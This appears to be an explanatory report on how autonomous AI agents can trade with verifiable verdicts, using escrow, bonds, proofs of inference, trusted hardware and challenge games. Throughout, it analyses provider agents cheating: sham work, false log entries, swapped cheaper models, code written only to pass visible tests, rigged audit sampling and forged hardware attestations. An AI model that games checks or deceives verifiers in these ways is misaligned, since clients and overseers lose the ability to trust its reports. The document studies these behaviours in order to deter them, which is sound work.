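# Verifiable verdicts as a basis for trade between autonomous AI agents

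## What a verdict is and when a trade needs one

An AI agent is an AI system that can negotiate, act and pay without a person approving each step. It works on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends. Agents have begun to buy from one another as well as from people. For example, an agent with a few thousand documents to sort may find it cheaper to hire another agent than to sort them itself. The agent that buys the work is the client, and the agent that sells it is the provider. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect this kind of trade to run "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". In one of their examples, a robot does a nearby task for another robot, which pays it for the time and energy spent.

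If no person watches the trade, the agents need another way to establish whether the provider did the work. A verdict is a recorded finding on whether a provider or a client did what they agreed to do. The verifier, which produces the verdict, can be a program, a challenger who disputes the result, an AI judge or a human jury. A verdict is verifiable when a third party can check its grounds without trusting the verifier.

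### The problem of exchange

Trade had this problem long before computers. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, points out that some time always passes between the two halves of a trade, so at least one side can take what it has received and not deliver. People will therefore turn down a trade that would benefit both of them unless the side that moves second can commit in advance to delivering.

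Greif sets this out as a game between two players. Suppose, for example, that a client offers $10 to have a batch of documents sorted, and the sorted batch is worth $15 to it. Honest sorting costs the provider $6. A sham job, in which the provider labels the files more or less at random, costs it $2 and is worth nothing to the client. If the client pays in advance and the provider works honestly, the client gains $5 and the provider gains $4. If the provider cheats, it gains $8 and the client loses $10. Once paid, the provider does better by cheating. The client can foresee this, so it does not pay, and the two miss a possible combined gain of $9. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the game as Greif states it.

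The client learns nothing from a provider's promise to do the work, because sending a promise takes no effort and a provider that intends to cheat will send the same one as an honest provider. Payment on delivery does not help either, because the client can refuse to pay after the provider has spent its $6.

People who buy from strangers rarely think about any of this, because they can rely on courts and registered companies. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that trade across time, or through agents, presumes property, contract and agency law, and that firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. They found no comparable system of identity and registration for AI agents. A client that meets an unfamiliar provider online may not know who runs it, where that person is, or whether the provider will exist under the same name next week.

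In Greif's account, an institution that links past conduct to future reward solves the problem. He lists what one has to find out about any such institution: which sanctions follow a breach, how those who apply them get the relevant information, why they do not shirk that duty, and why offenders do not run away. A verdict supplies only the information, so even a perfectly accurate one can leave a cheat unharmed.

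Escrow and bonds both make who gets the money depend on a verdict. Escrow is payment that a third party or a program holds until a verdict determines whether it goes to the provider or back to the client. A bond is money that a party deposits in advance and loses if a verdict goes against it. Slashing means taking that bond automatically. Both arrangements need a verifier to decide whether the work was done. Without one, an escrow program can hold the payment safely but cannot determine who should receive it.

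### What the parties see and what others can check

Economists distinguish between what the parties to a contract can observe and what a court, or whoever else enforces the contract, can verify. *A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts* (Dimitri, 2018) argues that the court's task is harder because it has to both reach the right conclusion and justify it.

His example is a bet on the weather. If it rains tomorrow, a pays b one euro, and if it snows, b pays a. It rains and a refuses to pay. The court learns that many people were in the streets, there was some sunlight, almost everybody was wet, the streets were wet and there was thunder. It should conclude that it rained, without relying on the sunlight. It should also be able to reject a claim by b that a very humid day counts as a rainy one. The parties don't need that last ability, because they only have to recognise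 rain and snow when they occur.

In Dimitri's formal version, an event is verifiable if there could be a court that, in every possible state of the world, either correctly believes that the event happened or correctly does not believe it, and in both cases knows its own belief. Knowing its own belief represents the court's ability to give reasons for its verdict. He shows that the court must have in mind exactly the states that can occur, while the parties may overlook some of them. His definition ignores cost, so a contract counts as verifiable if some monitoring device could settle it, "however expensive". Most economists call a contract verifiable only if such a device is actually available, and this stricter sense is the relevant one for a $10 job.

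In the document example, the client can open a few files and see that the labels are nonsense, but an outsider who holds only a fingerprint of the delivered batch cannot. Even an outsider with all the files may not know what the client meant by "sorted". *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the classic case of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and needs pure coal, but cannot specify in advance what purity means because there are so many possible impurities. Ten years later the impurity that matters turns out to be ash, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver coal full of it. A court that finds for the mine has made no mistake, because the agreement left out what the buyer cared about. No verifier can restore it afterwards without adding terms of its own.

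A client that can recognize bad work can stop buying from that provider without convincing anyone else. A trade needs a verdict when someone other than the client must act, such as a program that holds escrow, a contract that takes a bond, or a stranger deciding whether to hire the same provider next month. None of them saw the work, and the client has its own reasons to complain, so they need grounds they can check.

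### The honesty condition

To see how good a verdict has to be, suppose the verifier checks a job with probability q. It condemns the provider with probability d if it checks a sham job, and with probability f if it checks an honest one. A condemned provider loses L in total, including the refunded price, a bond and future business.

An honest provider in the example then expects to earn 10 − 6 − qfL dollars. A cheating one expects 10 − 2 − qdL. The price appears on both sides and drops out, and honesty pays when q(d − f)L is at least 4. In general, with s for the amount that cheating saves:

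q(d − f)L ≥ s

This is the honesty condition, a more explicit form of Greif's remark that exchange takes place if the sanctions for reneging are high enough relative to the gains. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) similarly weighs what an AI provider can gain from a single betrayal against its lost stake, the cost of starting again and the business it gives up. The paper's model assumes that every provider that cheats loses its stake and no honest provider does, which amounts to setting q and d to one and f to zero, but real verifiers fall short of that.

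If a verifier checks one job in five (q = 0.2), catches nine shams in ten (d = 0.9) and fails one honest job in twenty (f = 0.05), then q(d − f) is 0.17. L must therefore be at least $4 ÷ 0.17, or about $23.50, which is more than twice the price of the job. Escrow alone is not enough, because a provider that can lose only its $10 payment gains by cheating. The client can ask for a bond of about $14 on top of the escrow, or check more often. With L fixed at $10, q must rise to about 0.47, or nearly every second job.

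A second condition is that the expected cost of checking must stay below the $9 of value the trade creates, which is the $15 the batch is worth less the $6 that honest work costs. If the verifier checks one job in five, a single check may cost up to $45. At a rate of 0.47, it may cost only about $19. If the client alone pays for checks out of its $5 gain, the limits fall to $25 and a little over $10. Cheap checks matter because they permit a high q, which is the only way to deter cheating when there is no large penalty to threaten. The provider must also be unable to predict which jobs the verifier will check, or it will work honestly on those and cheat on the rest.

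The values of d and f depend on how well the verdict resists fabrication. A provider that can make sham work look real lowers d, and anyone who can fabricate evidence against honest providers raises f. In both cases, the penalty needed to keep the provider honest on the sorting job rises quickly.

| Verifier | q | d | f | Smallest L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every job | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | $4.71 |
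| Checks one job in five | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | $23.53 |
| Misses half of all shams | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $44.44 |
| Misses half, and condemns a quarter of honest work | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $80.00 |
| Condemns honest and sham work equally often | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no penalty suffices |

In the $80 case, an honest provider has a one-in-twenty chance of losing $80 on each job. That is an expected loss of $4, which equals its whole profit, so it gains nothing on average by entering the market. A larger penalty can therefore make up for a poor verifier only up to a point. Bonds also tie up money that the provider could use elsewhere, and Gatta and colleagues model this as a cost of operating honestly.

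The condition has to hold for every way of cheating, and modest cheating can be harder to deter than blatant cheating. Suppose the provider sorts nine-tenths of the batch properly and fakes the rest, saving 40 cents. If the verifier detects this only one time in ten and has a false-alarm rate of one in twenty, then q(d − f) is 0.01 and the penalty has to be $40, compared with $23.50 to deter faking the whole batch.

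No verifier can provide L itself, which has to come from some kind of institution. Greif mentions courts, social sanctions and the loss of reputation and future business. Sometimes an ordinary commercial relationship is enough. A provider that expects six more jobs from the same client, at $4 profit each, has about $24 to lose if the client leaves. If it values next month's profit about as highly as today's, it can do without a bond or an outside verifier. Two agents that will never meet again have no such relationship to rely on.

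Clients can cheat too. Once the client has the sorted files, it can falsely declare them worthless and ask for its $10 back. A sham job saves the provider only $4, so the client has more to gain from cheating. If someone reviews rejections at the same rate and with the same accuracy as in the base case, deterring the client takes a penalty of nearly $59. Requiring bonds only from providers leaves this larger incentive unaddressed.

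### Six questions in one dispute

So far the verdict has answered a single question, whether the provider did the job. A real dispute can raise several more. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, separate six, which look like this for the sorting job:

- Authorisation: did the principal allow the client to spend $10 and to send these files to an outsider?
- Execution: what did the provider actually run, and on which files?
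- Performance: do the labels meet the agreed standard?
- Attribution: if they do not, who or what caused the failure? It could be the provider, a model that the provider rented, or a corrupted upload from the client.
- Loss: what harm followed? Perhaps the client only has to sort the batch again, or perhaps its principal missed a legal deadline.
- Settlement: what happens now to the $10, to any bond and to the provider's record?

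Evidence on one of these is often poor evidence on the next. A signed mandate shows that the client had permission to buy, and a complete log shows what the provider ran, but the labels may still be wrong. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan mention an AI travel agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The user may have authorised the purchase, the payment may be valid and the airline may fly exactly as booked. The buying agent made the mistake, so a verdict on the airline's performance would miss it.

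Attribution matters to the honesty condition because a verifier that looks only at the labels, and never checks whether the client's upload was corrupted, will condemn honest providers for faults that are not theirs, which raises f. The list is useful for this kind of diagnosis whether or not one accepts the rest of the paper, in which the two authors propose their own clearing protocol and argue that commerce between agents cannot scale without a neutral mechanism of that type. The claim about scale is a prediction, and they offer no market data for it.

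### Payment standards and the five views

Ways for agents to pay each other have developed faster than any way of judging what they paid for. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for a web service within the web request. According to Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the server answers a request with the web's "Payment Required" code, the client sends the request again with a signed payment, and the server returns the resource after the payment has settled. Coinbase handed the protocol to a new foundation whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe, according to a July announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026).

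In Greif's terms, x402 makes the client move first. *A402* (2026) points out that a malicious or broken provider can therefore take the money and return nothing. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) explains that none of the protocol's three payment schemes changes this, because in each of them entitlement to the money depends on the client's signature and the provider's own accounts, and none includes a hold that lapses if the provider fails to deliver. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, concludes more generally that a settled payment shows only that money moved.

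For many purchases this is probably tolerable. *A402* reports that x402 carried more than 100 million payments worth $24 million in its first seven months, which works out to about 24 cents each. A client that loses 24 cents can go elsewhere next time. A verdict on such a purchase would also have to be very cheap. If the trade creates ten cents of value and a check costs a dollar, the client can afford to check fewer than one purchase in ten. Verdicts become more worthwhile as jobs get larger and their results get harder to assess at a glance.

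Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain cover other parts of the problem. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) provides public registries for agents' identities, ratings and validation results, but does not cover payment. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes escrowed jobs in which an evaluator decides who gets the money. The evaluator may be the client itself, and a rejection is final, so the false rejection described above would bring such a client a full refund with no appeal. Outside evaluators can also be corrupt. In the developers' forum thread on *ERC-8183*, one contributor who favoured slashable stakes for evaluators added that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. This is the honesty condition applied to the verifier instead of the provider.

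People who work on this problem broadly agree that some such condition has to hold, but they differ on what a verdict should rest on, with five main views. The first is that trades should settle only on what a machine can prove, which makes wrong verdicts nearly impossible but excludes work that no machine can check. The second is that certainty is unnecessary if providers stake money on their results and anyone who finds an error can challenge them for a reward. The third is that most paid work has no provably right answer, so an AI judge or a human jury must decide whether it was good enough. The fourth is that a shared record of past verdicts is enough, because a provider with a good reputation has future business to lose. Milgrom, North and Weingast considered in 1990 how far reputation can serve traders as a bond for good behaviour. The fifth is that a person or company must be responsible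 for the agent, because software can abandon its name and record, and a penalty has to fall on someone who cannot do the same.

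## The view that trades should settle only on what a machine can prove

If the verifier on the sorting job checked every batch and never made a mistake, q and d would equal one, f would equal zero, and the honesty condition would become L ≥ $4. The $10 in escrow already meets that condition, so the client would not need a bond from the provider, a record of its past work, or to know who runs it. A dishonest client could not reject good work either, because a program would decide whether the work passed.

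Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, reaches the same position through a legal argument. Nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and shutting it down is about the most severe penalty available. Xu therefore uses a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as the agreement, escrow agent and court. The client deposits its payment in the contract, the provider submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the task, and the contract releases the payment once it has verified the proof.

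Anyone can repeat such a court's check and get the same result, so bribing whoever ran it first achieves nothing. Checking a proof often takes seconds, although producing one can take far longer. Xu prices a single query to a model at a tenth of a cent, which is too little to cover the cost of a hearing. How much a trade benefits depends on the kind of proof.

### Tests, logs and re-execution

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. If a client has the hash of a dataset, a contract can pay whoever delivers a matching file. A match proves that the file is identical to the one requested, assuming only that nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. But the client needs the hash in advance, so this works for fetching existing data and not for new work.

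New work needs an acceptance test, a program that the parties agree on beforehand and run on what the provider delivers. For example, the test might check a timetable for clashes, and a pass would establish that there are none. The parties have to assume that the test covers what the client cares about and that the provider cannot interfere with the machine that runs it.

Logs are weaker evidence. The provider records each step it takes and signs the record with a key that only it holds. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so nobody can change an early entry without changing all the later ones. If the client receives the latest hash while the job is running, the provider cannot later rewrite the entries up to that point. The signatures and hashes show who wrote the log and that it has not changed since, but a provider can still log that it read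 files it never opened. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rejects signed receipts because the signer is the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

Re-execution means running the same program on the same input and comparing the results. A match establishes that the output is correct for that program, but the check takes roughly as much computation as the original job. It also requires the program to give the same output each time, which language models often don't. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that models normally run in rounded arithmetic, whose results vary slightly with the GPU routine, the number of requests the server handles together and the order of the additions. These differences can change a word, which then changes every word after it. The checker also needs the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), the full prompt and the random seed. Song points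 out that customers of a closed model never have these.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware lets a client check a closed model without running the job twice. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that it ran the code the client wanted, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains. The client has to trust the chipmaker's keys and design, and usually has to assume that nobody has tampered with the machine. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to properties of large models, trusts the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU and leaves physical attacks out of scope.

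This is a lot to assume in a trade between strangers, because the provider's principal may own the machine and has a motive to tamper with it. Tampering has also become cheap. Two attacks in autumn 2025 each needed about $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, whose own blockchain uses such hardware. In TEE.fail, the later attack, a small device placed between a memory chip and the motherboard reads the traffic, from which the attacker recovers the key that signs attestations. This took about 15 minutes. The researchers then forged an attestation full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's checks at the highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also compromise Nvidia's protection for GPUs, so an attacker can run AI workloads without any protected environment.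 Intel and AMD both say that their products are not meant to defend against physical attacks of this kind.

Some attacks need no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. An attacker with the seed can forge attestations for any version of the firmware. A client can refuse attestations from Milan chips, but only once it knows about the attack.

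A sham sorting job saves the provider $4, so $1,000 of equipment pays for itself after 250 jobs if the stolen key stays valid that long. Clients could accept only machines in guarded data centres, but according to the Ritual essay, a standard attestation from Google's cloud does not show that the machine is on Google's premises, and someone could get an identical-looking one by running Google's published firmware in a basement. Intel has published a format in which data-centre operators can sign for the machines they control. Using it would help, but the client would again be trusting a company to keep attackers out.

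### Proofs of inference

Inference means running a trained model on an input. A cryptographic proof of inference can establish that a particular model produced a particular output, even if no one trusts the machine that ran it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model, writes the computation as equations in whole numbers, and proves that it has intermediate values satisfying every equation.

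Many of these equations are very long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the usual technique, sumcheck, which checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the prover must answer with a simple polynomial that fits its earlier answers. A prover that starts from a false sum will almost certainly fail in some round.

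The proof is reliable only if the cryptography is sound, the equations describe the model correctly and the commitment belongs to the model the client thinks it is buying. With an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For closed models, *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a valid proof establishes that the output is consistent with the committed weights, but not how much computation the provider spent. A provider could commit to weights that fit the advertised architecture but take almost no computation to run.

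Producing these proofs still takes a lot of computing time, though the amount has fallen quickly. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg's Sable, from November 2026, proves 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving takes Sable 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, far too large for a blockchain contract to check, so for now an auditor would have to check it and report the result to the contract.

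Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in the same month. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and are about 18.8 MB each. According to Song, generating a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as ordinary serving software takes to process the prompt. Solberg says that a FlashProve proof by default covers only the one token that follows a given text, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply.

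Both systems prove that a whole-number version of the model was run, and this version differs a little from the one providers normally serve. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions. A provider that honestly ran the normal version may therefore be unable to prove that it did, and would have to sell the whole-number version instead.

### Checking only part of the computation

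Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give up certainty on each query and in return make the proof nearly free. A neural network computes in layers, and each value in a layer depends on values in the layer before and on the weights between them. Their client checks a single path through these layers:

1. A public repository holds a commitment to the correct model's weights.
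2. The provider runs the query and sends the output, with a commitment to every intermediate value.
3. The client sends a random number. This selects one value in the output layer, then one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. The provider reveals the values along this path, all the values that feed into them and the weights involved.
5. The client recomputes each value on the path and rejects the output if any of them is wrong.

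The path has to run through every layer because substituted models tend to differ from the real one only in the later layers. If the check covered only one random value, that value would often be in an early layer, and the substitute would pass.

For the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the same machine, about 67,000 times as long. The proof is larger than zkLLM's because it has to include some of the model's weights.

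| Method | Model | Time to produce | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof with zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| One random path, Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms | 3.4 MB | 12.44 ms |
| Full proof, Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

A low chance of detection per check can be enough to catch a provider that keeps cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that each check catches a sham with probability 5%. The client then catches a provider that cheats on 100 queries in a row with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and on average this takes 20 queries. If the provider cheats on only one query in ten, the chance of catching it within 100 queries drops to 39%. A provider that cheats once and disappears has only a 5% chance of being caught.

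With sampling, the $10 in escrow is also no longer enough. If the chance of detection is 5% and there are no false alarms, the honesty condition for the sorting job requires a penalty of $80, so the provider must have something else to lose. Full proof was supposed to make that unnecessary. Anchuri and colleagues accept this and suggest their method for audits, repeated queries and providers that face penalties.

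The actual chance of detection depends on how the provider cheats. In the researchers' experiments, the method distinguished the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version, whose weights differ by only about 5%, and several attempts to forge intermediate values failed. But a provider that can invent values freely could change just one in a layer of N, and a random path would hit that value with probability at most 1/N. Llama-2-7B's layers are at least 4,096 values wide, so the chance of detection would be less than 0.03% per query. The researchers leave protecting language models against arbitrary tampering as an open problem.

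In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) sample whole blocks of the computation and prove each one in full. In their run on a model with 70 billion parameters, an audit of three randomly chosen blocks out of 161 had a 1.86% chance of covering a single bad block, and it would take 160 such independent audits to reach 95%. They also show that the random choice must come from outside the provider. If the provider can derive it from its own commitment, it can fabricate a value, see which blocks are chosen, and try again until the sample misses the fabrication. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The client therefore has to record one commitment per job before anyone draws the sample.

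### One settlement protocol, from escrow to release

Stone (2026), in *VCAP*, describes how a marketplace could tie payment to evidence of delivery. VCAP, or Verified Commerce for Agent Protocols, is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Stone, of the company SwarmSync.AI, submitted it as an individual, and it is not an adopted standard. The sorting job would go through it as follows:

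1. The client sends a description of the work, a budget and, if it likes, hints on how to verify the result. The provider accepts.
2. The marketplace places the client's $10 on hold.
3. The provider delivers the labelled files, or a link to them.
4. The marketplace asks a verifier to check the delivery.
5. The verifier returns a pass or a fail, a log of what it did and a hash of its evidence. Its signature also covers the escrow's reference number, so nobody can reuse an old pass for a new job.
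6. A pass releases the $10 to the provider and a fail refunds the client. If the verifier has not answered after 30 minutes, the default limit, the money stays on hold until a human reviewer decides.

The signature establishes which verifier issued the verdict and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the verdict is correct depends on the check, which can be as simple as searching a web page for a phrase. A page that reads "sorting complete" would pass a search for "complete". The draft also allows an AI model's assessment or a human review to serve as the check, which means that much of the proof it describes is a trusted verifier's signed opinion. The provider's delivery message can even include a field that skips the automated check. To settle strictly on proof, a marketplace would have to disable that field and accept only tests that both parties fixed in advance.

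### Whether the client got what it wanted

The main objection to this view is that a proof of execution does not show that the work was good. For the sorting job, it would show that a certain model read these documents and produced these labels. If the model is bad at sorting legal documents, or the provider gave it a careless prompt, the proof is still valid and the client still has a useless batch. Song's system also explicitly does not cover the truth of what outside tools return, so an agent that copies a wrong address from a website can prove that it processed the wrong address correctly.

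One reply is to make the acceptance test the contract. The client offers $10 for any set of labels that passes a stated test, rather than for "sorted documents". For example, the client could label 50 randomly chosen documents itself and publish a hash of those labels before the work starts. After the provider delivers labels for the whole batch, the client reveals its 50, and the contract pays if the provider's labels match at least 45 of them.

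This works rather well in an example with five categories and an honest provider that labels 95% of documents correctly. The honest provider passes about 96% of the time, while one that labels at random almost never passes. A provider that fakes a tenth of the batch to save 40 cents passes about 39% of the time. A penalty of about 70 cents is enough to deter it, compared with $40 for the weak verifier considered earlier, and is well within the $10 in escrow.

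The client can cheat by publishing 50 wrong labels, failing an honest provider and keeping both the work and the money. A neutral party could prepare the labels instead, but that party would still be judging the work, only earlier. The problem disappears when both sides can read the test in advance, because the provider can run it before delivering.

Open tests suit work whose results are hard to find but easy to check. Examples of such results are the factors of a large number, a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check, and a delivery schedule that meets written constraints. Hashes suit the storage and retrieval of known files. Proofs of inference suit a client that is buying only the computation, such as 4,096 tokens from a named open model.

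Tests can only partly verify software. A test suite covers only the behaviour it exercises, and a provider that can read the tests can write code that passes them and does little else. Hiding the tests prevents this but again lets the client cheat. Nobody has a test for what the client is paying for in a market report, a negotiation or a piece of advice. Physical deliveries are difficult because a program can check the signature on a sensor's reading but not whether the parcel is on the doorstep.

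Even where a test exists, the client carries the risk of whatever the test leaves out, as Hart's power plant did with the ash in its coal. A delivery schedule can meet every written constraint and still send a driver across the city at rush hour, and the contract will require the client to pay for it.

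## The view that staked money and challenges can replace certainty

The parties can accept work by default and give everyone a limited time to object, instead of agreeing on a test in advance. The provider deposits a bond with its work. If nobody objects in time, the provider gets the bond back along with its pay. If somebody shows the work is bad, the provider loses the bond, and part of it goes to whoever caught the fault.

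The main argument for this view is that challenges burden honest providers less than proofs do. Proving a model's computation in full takes dozens of times as long as running it, and the provider has to do this for every job, including the honest ones. With challenges, an honest provider only has to do the work and leave a bond on deposit for a few days. Most work never needs checking, as long as a provider who lies would expect to lose more than the lie earns. The client doesn't need to know who the provider is, because the money is already on deposit and one honest challenger is enough to expose a bad result.

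Services called optimistic rollups already depend on this arrangement. They execute transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post only the results to it, where anyone can dispute them. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025.

### The challenge game

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Horus*, extend the idea to AI agents that hire other agents. Under their protocol, which comes from the company Operator Labs, the sorting job would go like this:

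1. The client posts the task, with its goal, the documents, and rules for doing and checking the work.
2. Providers offer to do it, each with a plan and a bond. The client picks one, and the network locks that provider's bond.
3. The provider delivers the labels and its evidence for them, and a challenge period begins.
4. If nobody challenges, the result becomes final and the provider recovers its bond.
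5. A challenger who thinks the labels are wrong deposits a bond too and submits its own evidence.
6. The network selects one or more verifiers, who rule for the provider or the challenger. They commit to their votes before revealing them, so that none can copy another.
7. Anyone can challenge the ruling, which brings in new verifiers. This continues until a ruling survives a challenge period unopposed.
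8. The protocol slashes the losers, who may be the provider, a challenger whose complaint failed, or verifiers whose ruling did not stand.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

If the verifiers had to redo the whole job, settling each dispute would take at least as much work as the job itself. Refereed delegation avoids this for computations. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed it for a user who sends the same program to several cloud providers. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde* that two parties that start from the same state and end with different results must have a first step at which they diverge. A referee with very little computing power can find that step and run only that step.

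Suppose the program has a million steps. Both parties keep a hash of the machine's state after each step. The referee asks both for the hash at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half. Otherwise, it lies in the first. After 20 rounds of halving, a single step remains, and the referee runs it to see who was wrong.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) uses this method in Truebit, a market for computation in which Ethereum acts as the referee and anyone can be a challenger. Truebit speeds up the search by having the provider post several hashes per round. With ten per round, searching a million steps takes six rounds. A party that does not answer in time loses the dispute.

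Verde applies the method to neural networks. It first finds the training step at which two providers' results diverge, then the single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee computes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. At least two providers must do the job, which at least doubles the computation, and making their results match exactly adds around 60% for a small Llama model. The total is still far less than the computation needed to produce a proof.

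In *EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a committee settles disputes by rerunning the whole inference and comparing the outputs byte by byte. The outputs have to match exactly, because otherwise an honest provider can lose its bond over a rounding difference. In the paper's tests, 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 chips matched perfectly, but runs on an A100 never matched those on an H100. Each request therefore specifies the type of chip.

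### The verifier's dilemma

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assumed that at least one cloud provider was honest. Teutsch and Reitwießner doubt that anyone in a large public market would check other people's work for free, so challengers need a reason to do it. Shi and Joo require the bond B to satisfy B > F/P, where F is the cost of a challenge and P is the estimated probability that the work contains an error. If a challenge costs $1 and challengers expect one job in twenty to be bad, the bond must exceed $20. From this they conclude that providers will not cheat. But if providers stop cheating, P falls and challengers have less reason to challenge. If they expect only one job in a thousand to be bad, a $1 challenge requires a bond of more than $1,000.

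This is the verifier's dilemma. Let p be the share of jobs on which providers cheat, c the cost of checking a job, and R the reward for exposing a cheat. A challenger that checks a job expects to gain pR − c, so checking pays only if

p ≥ c/R

If a check costs c = $1 and catching a cheat earns R = $20, challengers break even when the cheating rate is 5%. Below that rate, they lose money on checking and stop, which makes cheating safe again. Above it, checking is profitable on average, so more challengers join and cheating becomes unprofitable. As a result, agents cheat some of the time, challengers check some of the time, and the cheating rate stays at about 5%.

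The provider's incentives determine how often challengers check. If the $20 reward is the provider's whole bond, and a provider caught cheating also forfeits the $10 in escrow, it loses $30 when caught. A sham saves it $4, so it is indifferent between cheating and doing the work when challengers check 4 ÷ 30, or about 13%, of jobs. About 4.3% of all jobs are then shams that nobody catches. These cost the client an average of 43 cents per job, compared with the $5 it gains from an honest one. That loss is acceptable to a client with documents to sort, but not to one that a single bad result could ruin.

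Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, derive the same kind of equilibrium and show that a larger reward does not lead to more checking. In the sorting example, raising the bond to $200 cuts cheating to 0.5%, but challengers then check only about 2% of jobs. Adding challengers increases cheating, because they split the reward and each needs more cheating to break even. In the paper's numerical example, where a check costs $1 and the deposit is $1 million, false claims occur about once in a million with one checker and five times in a million with twelve.

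The dilemma is therefore mild for a rollup, whose deposits are far larger than the cost of a check, but serious for a $10 job. Cheaper checks would help a great deal, since at one cent per check and a $20 reward the threshold falls to 0.05%. Shi and Joo expect AI to bring the cost of checking close to zero, but they give no measurements.

### Paying for checks that find nothing

Truebit's solution is to plant errors. The provider commits to both a correct and an incorrect answer, and a random draw hidden from challengers determines which one it presents. About one task in a thousand gets the incorrect answer, and a challenger who reports it wins a jackpot. At that rate, a $1 check is worthwhile only if the jackpot is at least $1,000.

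Clients fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task. For the sorting job, which costs $6 to do honestly, the tax is $30 to $300, far more than the $9 of value the trade creates. Much of the tax is a safety margin to ensure that at least one challenger turns up for every task. If a single challenger reliably checked every job, a tax of $1 per job would be enough. A later proposal, *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), drops the jackpots and compares the answers of several solvers, each of which must prove that it did the computation independently. The client then pays for the same work more than once.

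Random tests can keep challengers from slacking. In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes a contract that occasionally picks one of a rollup's registered checkers and asks for two hashes that only someone who had done the computation would know. A checker that fails to answer pays a penalty, so it stays diligent if checking costs no more than the penalty times its chance of being picked. Lee puts the cost of checking at about 14 cents per ten-minute round. With ten checkers and a penalty of $498, a test in 0.28% of rounds is enough, which means each checker is tested about every 25 days. The tests cost very little, but running the ten checkers still costs $6,000 a month, at Lee's estimate of $600 each.

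For small jobs, auditing a sample makes more sense. An escrow program could set aside 20 cents from each sorting job and buy a $1 check on a random one in five. The program has to choose the jobs itself, because a client free to skip audits would do so once it trusted the provider. EigenAI plans similar small random audits, which usage fees could fund. Shi and Joo also suggest subsidising challengers to investigate results whether or not they expect to find anything wrong.

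### The bond for the sorting job

Suppose audits keep q at one in five and every dispute is settled by a computation nobody can get wrong. Then d is one, f is zero, and the honesty condition requires the provider to have at least $4 ÷ 0.2 = $20 to lose. The escrow already holds $10, so the bond must be at least $10.

A dispute over sorted documents is more likely to be about whether a letter amending a contract belongs under "contracts" or "correspondence". The verifiers have no step to rerun, so they have to give an opinion. If they condemn 80% of the shams they see (d) and 20% of the honest work (f), then q(d − f) falls to 0.12. The provider must then have about $33 to lose, which requires a bond of about $23.

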